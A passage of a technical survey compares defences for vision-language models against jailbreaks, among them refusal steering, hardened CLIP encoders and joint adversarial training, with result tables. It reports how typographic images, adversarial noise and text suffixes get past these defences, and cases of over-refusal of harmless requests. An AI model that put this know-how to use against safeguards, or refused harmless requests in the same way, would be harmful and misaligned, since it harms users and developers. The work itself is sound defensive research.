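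The limit in the fifth step is meant to keep activations in the region that text inputs produce. As a side effect, a request that barely counts as harmful gets as large a correction as an obviously harmful one at the same distance from the averages. This happens because the paper multiplies the projection by a strength that includes division by the projection's length, so the length cancels out.

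D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to describe harmful and harmless pictures from the ViSU dataset. They also tested HADES, a set of attacks that use harmful pictures, here paired with harmless-looking text. For HADES, ASR is the share of answers that Llama Guard did not rate safe. Utility is accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark related to MMMU-Pro. Each table cell shows the result before and after MARS.

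| Model | Refuses harmful pictures | Refuses harmless pictures | ASR, HADES | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 62.6% → 17.9% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 59.0% → 2.4% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 37.4% → 20.2% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 8.0% → 0.4% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
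| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 8.8% → 0.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Re-centring accounts for much of this. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless pictures and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. Even with it, InternVL3.5 refused one in ten, which would be too many for most products.

Qwen3.5 refused almost no harmless pictures, but its accuracy on MMMU fell by 12.6 points. That is a loss of a quarter of its correct answers, though the paper calls it modest over-refusal. On HADES, 88.3% of InternVL3.5's answers contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard rated only 79.8% safe, so at least 8.5% contained a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe. Either the model apologised and then helped anyway, or Llama Guard was wrong.

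Refusal on ViSU is also only a rough proxy for safety, because describing a harmful picture can be legitimate, as when a moderator needs to know what it shows.

### Transferring the response to harmful words

The correction by Xiao and colleagues, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), targets requests whose text looks harmless. The harm comes either from the image or from combining an image and text that are each harmless alone. Xiao and colleagues examined 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures on such requests. In 37% of them, the answer did not address the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, it addressed the risky content but not what that content meant for safety.

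SRT learns one vector and leaves the model's weights frozen:

1. Average the activations for requests with explicit harmful text that the model refuses, and subtract the average for risky image-text requests that it fails to refuse.
2. Do this at every layer, add each resulting vector to test requests, and choose the one that raises refusal most on risky requests relative to harmless ones.
3. Train that vector to keep its effect on risky requests while disturbing the activations and answers for harmless ones as little as possible.
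4. Add the trained vector at its layer when the model processes a request.

The most selective vectors came from around layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B. Similar vectors in later layers made the models refuse almost anything. Xiao and colleagues infer that the earlier vectors raise awareness of risk and the later ones trigger refusal.

| Model | ASR, harm only in combination (SIUO) | ASR, harmful picture (VLSBench) | ASR, typographic image (FigStep) | Utility (MME score) |
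|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.70% → 19.76% | 34.09% → 1.47% | 28.6% → 8.2% | 2390 → 2389 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.86% → 23.35% | 69.43% → 2.96% | 31.8% → 1.0% | 2111 → 2084 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.67% → 41.31% | 76.42% → 15.54% | 43.0% → 19.6% | 2177 → 2185 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.05% → 31.13% | 89.15% → 11.70% | 42.8% → 1.4% | 2082 → 2058 |

SRT trains on 300 harmful examples from VLSBench, which inflates its result on that benchmark. When Xiao and colleagues trained on SIUO instead, the ASR on VLSBench still fell to 3.16% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.67% for Gemma-3-12B, so most of the gain does not depend on training with VLSBench examples. The training also used all 217 MM-Vet questions as harmless examples, which makes MM-Vet a poor test of utility here. MME does not overlap with the training data, and scores on it barely changed.

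Results were less favourable on another benchmark, HoliSafe, where 59% to 91% of attacks pairing harmful images with harmless text still succeeded after SRT, depending on the model. The test checks only for refusal phrases, which can overstate ASR, but it scored the undefended models the same way.

Xiao and colleagues give no over-refusal rate. They report that the share of answers to SIUO that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.18% to 69.88% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the vector doesn't make the model refuse everything. But SIUO contains only risky requests, so it can't show how often the model refuses harmless ones. One example that the paper presents as a success also raises doubts. A user asks how to invite a musical friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the model declines to help because the picture shows the friend with one arm, although a tactful suggestion would have been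 more useful.

### Building the correction into the weights

MMAligner uses the boundary that Zhang and colleagues measured as a target for training. It first finds the layer where typed harmful and harmless requests differ most. For an image request, it then measures the distance along the refusal direction from the average harmless image request, $\mu_{\text{safe}}$, and compares it with the boundary $\tau$:

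$$\delta(x) = \big(h(x)-\mu_{\text{safe}}\big)\cdot\hat r - \tau$$

Training pushes $\delta$ above zero for harmful requests. A softer upper limit discourages pushing it so high that the model's writing breaks down, and another term keeps the activations of harmless requests close to their original values. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the average refusal rate for harmful image requests to 99% on four models, with less than a 2% loss of utility. This is a refusal rate, not an ASR, and a developer would still have to check for over-refusal on harmless images that look alarming. Someone who downloads the model cannot remove this protection by leaving out a processing step, as they could with the run-time methods.

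A developer who trains a new VLM could act earlier and keep the gap small while the fusion mechanism learns to pass on images. LLaVA's training objective does not do this, but an added penalty could:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} + \beta\, d(\text{image vectors},\ \text{text vectors})$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two sets of vectors, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that distance. Such a model would need no correction at run time.

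A large $\beta$ could do harm, though, because some of the gap carries visual information that text lacks. Guo and colleagues found that subtracting too much of the shift at run time reduced general ability, and a strong penalty in training might do the same. Moving images closer to text on average also doesn't guarantee that a picture of a weapon will be represented near a sentence about one. TGA aims to remove the gap completely, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods with no specific safeguard for utility.

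### Why a working refusal direction goes unused

Text refusal directions work on images even though unmodified models often answer harmful image requests, because refusal depends on two steps. Earlier layers must recognise that a request is harmful and move its activations towards refusal. Later layers then turn those activations into a refusal. Steering moves the activations directly, so it shows that the later layers can produce a refusal even if the earlier layers fail to recognise the harm.

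This also explains why successful steering is weak evidence that a direction can detect harmful inputs. Zhang and colleagues could make models refuse harmless pictures most of the time. A direction that can trigger refusal is useful as a defence only with a separate test for when to apply it, such as the projection after re-centring in MARS or the response to a small correction in ReGap.

Findings on where image requests lie relative to refusal are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful image requests fall short of refusal, whereas D'Incà and colleagues found that images of all kinds already point towards refusal in Gemma 3. Yet Gemma 3 refused only 18.2% of the harmful images and 0.1% of the harmless ones, probably because the point at which a model starts to refuse also differs between text and images. Zhang and colleagues measured distances from the average harmless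 image request and estimated a separate boundary for images, while the raw projection in Gemma 3 was not adjusted in this way. A threshold set on typed requests therefore shouldn't be applied to images unchanged.

### When a linear correction should fail

Subtracting one vector assumes that all images shift activations in much the same way. If photographs in the toy example move the first coordinate by −4 and screenshots move it by −1, the average shift is −2.5. A harmful request that sits at 5 when typed falls to 1 when sent as a photograph, and the correction raises it only to 3.5, so the model still answers. A harmless request at 3 falls to 2 when sent as a screenshot, and the correction raises it to 4.5, so the model refuses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that separate vectors for different media might work better than their single average.

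A correction also cannot restore a refusal that the model never learned. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions that D'Incà and colleagues used to compute its direction. MARS still raised the model's refusal rate by 28.1 points on harmful pictures and 32.1 points on HADES. Even a weak direction therefore helps somewhat, but many attacks would get through.

When harm arises only from the combination of picture and text, a model that doesn't work out what the combination means has little in its activations for a correction to amplify. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, ShiftDC raised Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR on one set of such requests from 56.68% to 86.49%. A caption of a harmless picture beside a harmless question may look even safer than the original, which would move the activations the wrong way. SRT cut the same ASR to 19.35%, but it had learned from risky image-text pairs.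 Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to attacks whose intent someone could express in text, which excludes harm that exists only in the picture.

A developer can test for some of these problems before installing a correction. One check is to compute the shift separately for photographs, screenshots, charts and typographic images. If the resulting vectors differ widely, one average won't work for every image type. Another check is to project harmful and harmless image requests onto the refusal direction after re-centring. If the two groups still overlap, a stronger push will block more attacks only by also refusing more harmless requests, and the model needs training or a separate filter. Both checks require access to the activations, so customers who use a closed model through its provider's interface cannot run them or apply the corrections themselves.

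## Hardening the vision encoder alone

Developers can also harden a VLM's vision encoder by adversarially training it alone. This changes how the VLM processes altered images but leaves the language model and its refusals as they are. Hardening can weaken attacks that use optimised noise, but it can't protect against text-only requests, and there is little reason to expect it to stop typographic images.

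### Keeping the embedding in place

LLaVA and many other VLMs use the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Adding faint noise to a picture can change its embedding greatly, and the language model then receives wrong information about the picture.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained the encoder to resist such noise with a method called FARE:

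$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \big\|\mathcal{V}_\theta(x_i+\delta)-\mathcal{V}_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_\theta$ is the encoder in training and $\mathcal{V}_0$ a frozen copy of the original. Each training image goes through three steps:

1. Compute the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image.
2. Search for the permitted noise $\delta$ that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from it. The search takes ten small steps along the gradient and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.
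3. Adjust $\theta$ to bring the embedding of the noisy image back towards the original one.

This method needs no labels or harmful examples. Training takes two passes through ImageNet, which uses about 0.2% of the compute that went into CLIP. A developer can put the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining anything else, because unaltered images should keep roughly their old embeddings.

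An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify noisy images into ImageNet's categories. This distorted the embeddings of images outside those categories, a problem that *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes as over-fitting. On four captioning and visual question-answering benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 76.2 with the original CLIP, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA.

The limit $\epsilon$ is usually written as a fraction of 255, such as 8/255, because each pixel stores its red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each number rise or fall by up to 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. According to Schlarmann and colleagues, people can't see noise of 2/255 but might notice 4/255 if they look closely.

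Small noise limits suit attacks on an unsuspecting user, in which a third party posts an altered picture online. Noise of 4/255 made LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choosing in all 150 trials with the original CLIP encoder, but in none with an encoder trained with FARE at that limit. Someone who wants to jailbreak a VLM, however, supplies the picture and does not need to hide the noise, so jailbreak tests allow much more of it.

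### Why text-only requests gain nothing

Text-only requests bypass the vision encoder, which is why unlearning in LLaVA's encoder alone left them unprotected. Without an image, the model's answer is $y_T = \mathcal{L}_\sigma(e_T)$, which doesn't contain the encoder's weights $\theta$, so hardening doesn't change the probability of any answer. The relative ASR reduction on text-only requests is therefore zero, and the transfer gap equals the whole reduction on images, so better hardening widens the gap.

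The argument holds only if the rest of the model stays unchanged and the input contains no image. An application that attaches a blank image to every request would violate the second condition.

Hardening the vision encoder can indirectly affect how a model answers a typed jailbreak sent with an image, because it slightly changes the vectors that the image contributes. The loss doesn't reward refusal, so hardening could make harmful answers either more or less common. Schlarmann and colleagues sent 40 harmful typed requests with an unaltered image to LLaVA-1.5. The model gave 12 harmful answers with the original encoder and 13 with the hardened one. Harmful answers about disinformation rose from 5 to 8, while those in two other categories fell by one each. These changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

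### Jailbreaks that use noise

The same 40 requests show what hardening does achieve. This table gives the number that got a harmful answer when the image carried noise optimised against the encoder in use:

| Limit on the noise | Original CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

FARE had trained this encoder against noise of up to 4/255, but the encoder still helped at 16 times that limit. At 16/255, noise added 12 harmful answers with the original encoder and 2 with the hardened one. Hardening did not stop LLaVA from answering the dozen or so requests that it answered even without noise. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary, warn that it might overestimate robustness and say that the language side needs its own defence.

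Hardening also helps against attackers who use the public CLIP encoder to create their noise. Noise made for OpenFlamingo, another VLM that uses CLIP, cut LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, but LLaVA with the hardened encoder still scored 108.8. This advantage shrinks if attackers can also get the hardened encoder, and FARE's encoders are public.

### Legible text survives

A typographic image contains the harmful request as written text, so the attack needs no adversarial noise. FARE's loss trains the new encoder to reproduce the old encoder's embedding of any unaltered image. If training succeeds perfectly, the language model receives the same vectors for a typographic image as before, and with them the same harmful request.

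*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) gives some support for this. It rendered 1,000 harmful prompts as images and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B. Attacks succeeded more often when the image's embedding was closer to that of the typed prompt (distance and ASR correlated at −0.71 to −0.93). Heavy blur and similar damage increased the distance by 10–12% and lowered ASR by 34–96%. The distances came from two separate embedding models, so they only approximate what happens inside the four VLMs. Legibility could also explain both the short distances and the successful attacks, but either way, the attacks depend on information that an encoder preserves when it keeps text legible.

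Hardening might still weaken typographic attacks as a side effect, if it makes the encoder worse at reading text. FARE lowered LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in pictures, from 37.1% to 27.6%. But large, clear letters probably remain readable, and a VLM that can't read the text in an attack image will also struggle to read harmless documents, such as electricity bills.

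Other methods are designed to make that trade. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the attention heads in CLIP that pass information about written text between parts of the image, and switches them off. This improved classification accuracy by up to 22.06% on ImageNet pictures with misleading words added, and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, report improvements of up to 46.9% with a similar method. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) extends the idea to VLMs, which then answer questions about pictures with misleading text more accurately.

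In all three, the written words distract from an object the model should recognise, whereas in a typographic jailbreak the words are the request. Suppressing them might stop the attack, but we can't infer the size of that effect from how well a model identifies a dog with "cat" written across it. *Dyslexify* recommends its encoders only where the risk of manipulation by text outweighs the value of reading it, which rules out most VLMs that handle documents.

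### Encoders that need not match CLIP

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) argues that staying close to CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. FARE trains the encoder to reproduce the embeddings of the original CLIP, which was never robust. Some of those embeddings probably depend on fine detail that noise can destroy, in which case no encoder could recover them from the noisy image. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) had already attributed the weakness of existing defences to limited adversarial fine-tuning.

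The 2026 study instead takes encoders that others had trained adversarially from an early stage, and trains LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them. Since training a VLM for every candidate is expensive, it first applies a cheaper test:

1. Freeze the robust encoder $\mathcal{V}_r$ and train one matrix $W$ to map its features onto CLIP's, by minimising $1-\cos\big(\mathcal{V}_0(x),\,W\mathcal{V}_r(x)\big)$ over many images.
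2. Use the mapped features to classify images by comparing them with CLIP's embeddings of the category names.
3. Add noise of up to 1/255 and see how much accuracy remains.

An encoder does well only if its features capture meaning as CLIP's do and still capture it when the image is noisy. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which were adversarially trained on image-caption pairs from the web, did much better than encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone.

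The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with some of these encoders. The attack uses noise of up to 8/255 and retries any images it fails on at first. Captioning scores are averages over two benchmarks, and visual question accuracy is an average over four.

| Encoder | Captions | Captions, attacked | Questions | Questions, attacked | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
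| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% | 31.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 39.0% |

The low-compute test correctly predicted that AdvXL-G would beat ViT-B/16. This is modest evidence that the test works, because ViT-B/16 is also a much smaller network and the reported test results don't include AdvXLCLIP-L, which Malik and colleagues chose as their main encoder.

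AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as CLIP and FARE, so size can't explain its advantage over FARE. The amount of adversarial training could explain it, because AdvXLCLIP-L trained on web-scale data and FARE only on ImageNet. Unlike FARE, AdvXLCLIP-L also didn't have to match CLIP's embeddings, but neither did ViT-B/16, which did worse than FARE under attack. Large-scale training on images with captions may therefore matter more than not having to match CLIP's embeddings. Running FARE's loss on the same web data would help to separate the two effects.

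AdvXLCLIP-L also recognizes text in images almost as well as the original CLIP. This helps users, but it removes the accidental protection against typographic images that poor text recognition might give.

A robust encoder helps only if the VLM has no other image encoder. When Malik and colleagues paired AdvXL-G with the original CLIP in one VLM, the average score under a simpler attack fell from 43.5 to 8.0, close to the 6.7 that CLIP scored alone. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, adversarially training the projector and language model raised scores further, to 43.5 on captions and 30.2% on questions. With the original CLIP, the same training cut the captioning score on unaltered images to 54.8 and produced no robustness.

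For developers who can't replace the encoder, Malik and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each image at run time. This raised the original CLIP's scores under attack to levels comparable to those of the robust models. The gain persisted when attackers averaged over many random draws of the noise, but they say it doesn't hold against fully adaptive attackers who have the model's weights.

### Toxic answers from the stronger encoders

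For jailbreaks, Malik and colleagues combined optimised images with about 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic language. An automated classifier then counted the toxic answers:

| Limit on the noise | Original CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L with further adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 271 | 261 |

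AdvXLCLIP-L nearly halved the number of toxic answers at the largest noise limit, 64/255, from 503 with the original CLIP to 271. FARE did worse than no defence at that limit. But the study gives no count for unaltered images, so we can't tell how many of the 271 toxic answers the noise caused. The attack was also weaker than it could have been, because the count for the original CLIP fell from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255. Any noise that fits within the smaller limit also fits within the larger one, so a perfect search would never do worse at the larger limit.

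Toxic language is also a different harm from useful help with a dangerous request. These VLMs have retrained language models, so the argument that hardening the vision encoder leaves responses to typed requests unchanged doesn't apply. Their refusals of typed requests could have become stronger or weaker, and a developer would have to test them again.

Both this study and *Robust CLIP* tested jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, so their results are weak evidence of how much protection a hardened encoder would add to a VLM with stronger refusals.

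### Hardening CLIP's text encoder

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied the same idea to CLIP's other half. Their method, LEAF, trains the text encoder to keep a sentence's embedding in place when someone changes a character:

$$\min_{\theta_T}\ \sum_i\ \max_{S':\ d(S_i,S')\le k}\ \big\|f_0(S_i)-f_{\theta_T}(S')\big\|_2^2$$

The distance $d$ is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn $S_i$ into $S'$, and training uses $k=1$. The search for a damaging change tries 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging one and then tries 50 random characters there. It rejects changes that create new English words, since these could alter the meaning. Without that rule, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

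The results form a two-by-two test, measured by accuracy under attack instead of ASR. The image attack adds noise of up to 2/255 to ImageNet pictures, and the text attack changes one character in a news item that the model must classify by topic.

| Hardened encoder | Accuracy, images attacked | Accuracy, text attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 0.0% | 60.1% |
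| Both | 46.0% | 63.2% |

Hardening one encoder did not improve robustness to attacks through the other channel. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not study attacks that alter image and text together, which might succeed even when both encoders are hardened.

LEAF would not protect typed requests to LLaVA, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. It matters for systems that do, such as image generators, image search and filters that compare pictures with descriptions of banned content. Even in those systems, its one-character limit covers typing errors and small disguises, but not role-play or a long attack suffix.

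### From classification to jailbreaks

Most of the evidence for hardened encoders comes from classification. Good accuracy under attack shows that noise within the tested limit seldom changes what the encoder recognises, which should make it harder to steer the language model with noise. Classification accuracy doesn't measure how the language model will respond to a harmful request that it has interpreted correctly.

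Encoders can rank differently on classification and jailbreak tests. On 13 classification datasets outside ImageNet, FARE averaged 61.1% accuracy on unaltered images and TeCoA 54.2%, but under jailbreak noise of 64/255, 23 of the 40 harmful requests succeeded with either encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested classification only up to 4/255, but jailbreaks up to 64/255. A developer choosing an encoder should therefore run the jailbreak test directly and include unaltered images, because this kind of training isn't meant to prevent harmful answers that occur without noise.

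## Adversarial training on both channels at once

Joint adversarial training attacks a VLM through both images and text during training. It teaches the language model to refuse, which hardening the vision encoder alone does not do. Two methods from 2025, ProEAT and SafeMLLM, brought the attack success rate close to zero on most of the attacks their developers tried. It is less clear whether training needs to include attacks on both channels, because few of the experiments compare joint training with training on one channel.

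### One training step in ProEAT

ProEAT, which its developers later renamed E2AT, keeps the vision encoder frozen and trains the projector and the language model. Its harmful examples are 520 questions from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, each paired with a photograph from ImageNet. Its ordinary examples come from the data that originally taught each model to answer questions about pictures. One training step has five parts:

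1. Search for noise, within a limit of 8/255, that makes the model more likely to go along with the harmful question when added to the photograph.
2. Search for a string of tokens that has the same effect when it follows the question.
3. Give the model the noisy photograph and the lengthened question together, and compute the loss on a refusal.
4. Give the model an unaltered ordinary image and question, and compute the loss on the normal answer.
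5. Weight the two losses, add them, and adjust the projector and the language model to lower the sum.

Using the earlier notation, with $\psi$ for the projector's weights and $\sigma$ for the language model's, the joint objective is

$$\min_{\psi,\sigma}\ W_n\,\underbrace{\ell\big(\mathcal{F}(x_I,x_T),\,y\big)}_{\mathcal{L}_n}\;+\;W_a\,\underbrace{\ell\big(\mathcal{F}(x_I'+\delta_I,\ x_T'\oplus s),\,y_r\big)}_{\mathcal{L}_a}\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$$

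Here $x_I$, $x_T$ and $y$ are an ordinary image, question and answer, while $x_I'$ is the photograph, $x_T'$ is the harmful question, $\delta_I$ is the noise, $s$ is the suffix and $y_r$ is the refusal. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the suffix follows the question.

ProEAT also trains the projector to give a noisy image nearly the same output as the clean one, much as FARE does for the encoder. FARE compares the encoder's output with that of a frozen copy of the original encoder, while ProEAT compares two outputs of the projector it is training. A projector that produced identical vectors for every image would therefore minimize ProEAT's loss. The ordinary training examples guard against this, since the model couldn't answer questions about images it couldn't tell apart.

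The last term compares the model's losses with those of a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\big[W_n(\mathcal{L}_n-\mathcal{L}_n^{\text{ref}})+W_a(\mathcal{L}_a-\mathcal{L}_a^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The developers added this term to keep the trained model's behaviour close to the reference. As written, it can't do this if the reference model is frozen, because the two reference losses are then constants and vanish from the gradient. The term's only effect is to multiply the gradient of the other two losses by $1+\alpha$. A KL divergence, like the one in the unlearning experiments, would penalise departures from the reference.

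### Reweighting the two losses

ProEAT sets the weights $W_n$ and $W_a$ from a moving average of each loss, which smooths out jumps between batches:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_t, \qquad W_n=\frac{M_n}{M_n+M_a}, \qquad W_a=\frac{M_a}{M_n+M_a}$$

Take some invented numbers, with $\beta = 0.9$. Early in training, the average loss is 1.0 on ordinary examples and 3.0 on attacks, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The next batch gives losses of 1.2 and 2.0. The new averages are

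$$M_n = 0.9\times1.0+0.1\times1.2 = 1.02, \qquad M_a = 0.9\times3.0+0.1\times2.0 = 2.90$$

and the new weights are 1.02/3.92 = 0.26 and 2.90/3.92 = 0.74. The weighted loss for this batch, before the reference term, is 0.26 × 1.2 + 0.74 × 2.0 = 1.79. Once the model refuses most attacks, its average loss on them might fall to 0.25 while the ordinary loss stays at 1.0. The weights would then be 0.8 for ordinary examples and 0.2 for attacks. Upper and lower limits stop either weight from taking over completely.

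The rule therefore concentrates training on whichever task is going worse. This could backfire if the model can't learn to resist some attack, because the rule would keep shifting weight from ordinary answers to that attack. If the developer sums the loss over all the tokens in an answer, a long description of a picture also has a larger loss than a one-sentence refusal, even if the model is equally sure of each token. Averaging over tokens avoids this.

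### What the other defences missed

The ProEAT paper compares its method with four other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using attacks from JailbreakV. The four include FARE, a hardened encoder; PAT, which optimises a protective text prefix; and BlueSuffix, which cleans up the image and the text before they reach the model. Three of the attack types use text (convoluted logic, persuasion and ready-made templates), and the other two use images (FigStep's typographic images and pictures related to the query).

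| Defence | Logic | Persuasion | Templates | FigStep | Query-related | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25% | 69% | 36% | 32% | 45.2% |
| Hardened encoder | 68% | 28% | 64% | 34% | 25% | 43.8% |
| PAT | 36% | 11% | 64% | 37% | 25% | 34.6% |
| BlueSuffix | 21% | 5% | 65% | 6% | 4% | 20.2% |
| VLGuard | 5% | 1% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 11.2% |
| ProEAT | 0% | 1% | 8% | 18% | 0% | 5.4% |

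As expected, the hardened encoder barely changed the success rates of the text attacks and FigStep. PAT nearly halved the success of logic attacks and more than halved that of persuasion attacks, but it did nothing against FigStep. Neither single-channel defence helped much against template attacks, which also succeeded at least half the time against BlueSuffix and VLGuard, even though both cover images and text.

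ProEAT has the lowest mean attack success rate (ASR) because it was the only defense that stopped most of the templates. It did worse than VLGuard and BlueSuffix on FigStep. On MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard did about as well as ProEAT. ProEAT cut the ASR from 29% to 1%, and VLGuard cut it to 0%.

Some comparisons in the table are less fair than they look. The developers ran BlueSuffix with Llama-3-8B as its base model to save compute, and a stronger model might have cleaned up the inputs better. A classifier based on LLaVA judged all the answers. JailbreakV sends its text attacks together with an image, so none of these attack success rates are for text-only requests.

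ProEAT gave similar results on two other models. It cut mean ASR from 26.6% to 0.2% on Bunny-4B, a small VLM with a frozen encoder, and from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2, whose developers had trained all its parts together. The paper credits this end-to-end training for mPLUG-Owl2's resistance to attacks with images. Its results don't support that, because 14% of FigStep attacks still succeeded on mPLUG-Owl2 and none on Bunny.

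mPLUG-Owl2 was also the one model on which a hardened encoder helped against typographic images, cutting the FigStep ASR from 32% to 4%. Its score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of ordinary visual questions, fell from 65.0% to 58.4%. The encoder may have become worse at reading text, though an overall score can't confirm that.

ProEAT raised LLaVA's score on LLaVA-Bench from 54.5% to 57.7%, while the hardened encoder and BlueSuffix lowered it. The comparison includes no LLaVA-Bench score for VLGuard, the closest competitor, although the paper criticises VLGuard for damaging the model's alignment of images with language.

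### Training Bunny on one channel or both

The closest test of whether ProEAT needs to attack both channels is an ablation on Bunny. Comparing complete defences can't show this, because they also differ in their data and training. In the ablation, the developers varied the number of search steps for image noise and for text suffixes. Setting either number to zero leaves that channel unaltered. The table gives separate averages for the three text attacks and the two image attacks.

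| Training | Text attacks | Image attacks | Mean of all five | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| Text only (10 steps) | 36.0% | 14.0% | 27.2% | 49.6% |
| Image only (10 steps) | 7.3% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 51.3% |
| Both (20 image, 10 text) | 3.3% | 12.5% | 7.0% | 54.7% |
| Both (10 image, 50 text) | 3.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

Training on text suffixes alone gave no overall protection. It halved the success rate of image attacks but unexpectedly raised that of the text attacks, from 23% to 40% for logic attacks and from 7% to 23% for persuasion attacks.

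Training with image noise alone did as well as one version of joint training. It reduced the success of text attacks by 71% and of image attacks by 75%, a transfer ratio of 0.94, where 1 would mean full transfer from images to text. Some or all of the protection against text attacks may instead come from refusal training, because every version also taught the language model to refuse typed harmful questions. The image-only version showed those questions beside a noisy photograph, without a suffix.

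The two runs with 10 image steps give the fairest test of adding text. Adding 50 text steps lowered the mean ASR from 7.2% to 2.4% and the LLaVA-Bench score from 51.3% to 48.6%. (The paper's table lists 50 text steps for the better run, but its discussion gives 10.) Joint training may therefore have an advantage over image noise alone, with some loss of utility.

One run of one model, after one pass through the data, can't establish a 5-point advantage. The test may also have been very small. The persuasion ASRs in the ablation are always 8%, 15% or 23%, which matches one, two or three successes out of 13. The FigStep ASRs are 0%, 5%, 14%, 23% and 32%, which all fit a set of 22 images. If the test used 22 FigStep images, the gap between image-only training (14%) and the first joint version (23%) is only two images.

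The ablation shows that training on text suffixes alone can fail badly, and that a joint run with the same number of text steps can succeed. It lacks a control run with zero steps in both channels, which would teach the same refusals without any noise or suffix, so we can't tell how much of the protection comes from adversarial training.

Two other runs removed parts of the method. Without projector training, 32% of FigStep attacks succeeded and the mean ASR was 9.4%. Without reweighting, the mean ASR was 5.8%, between the results of the two joint versions, so reweighting had no visible effect on safety. Its effect on utility is uncertain for the same reasons.

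### One headline from two checkpoints

Bunny's headline results suggest that a model can become almost immune to these attacks at hardly any cost. The mean ASR is 0.2%, and the LLaVA-Bench score is 54.7%, compared with 55.4% for the undefended model. But the paper's results by epoch show that these two figures come from different stages of training:

| Checkpoint | Mean ASR | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
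| After epoch 1 | 5.6% | 54.7% |
| After epoch 2 | 0.2% | 52.7% |
| After epoch 3 | 0.2% | 51.3% |

No checkpoint in these results has both the headline ASR and the headline utility. Reaching 0.2% ASR lowered utility by at least 2.7 points, rather than the headline 0.7.

The LLaVA results have a similar problem. Three of the paper's tables include what appears to be the same LLaVA-1.5 model, trained with noise of up to 8/255 and text suffixes and scoring 57.7% on LLaVA-Bench. Its FigStep ASR is 18% in the main comparison, 4% in a test of noise limits and 7% in a test of attack combinations. For query-related images, the three figures are 0%, 16% and 27%. Different test samples could explain these gaps, but then sampling could also explain differences of 10 or 20 points between methods.

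Raising the noise limit during training from 4/255 to 8/255 and then 16/255 lowered the FigStep ASR from 23% to 4% and then to zero. FigStep images carry no noise, so robustness to noise might extend to typographic images. The developers suggest that strong noise acts like image purification. However, LLaVA-Bench scores went from 52.9% to 57.7% and then to 52.4%, and there is no obvious reason for utility to peak at the middle limit. Results may vary by several points between runs, which would weaken this evidence.

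### The wording of refusals

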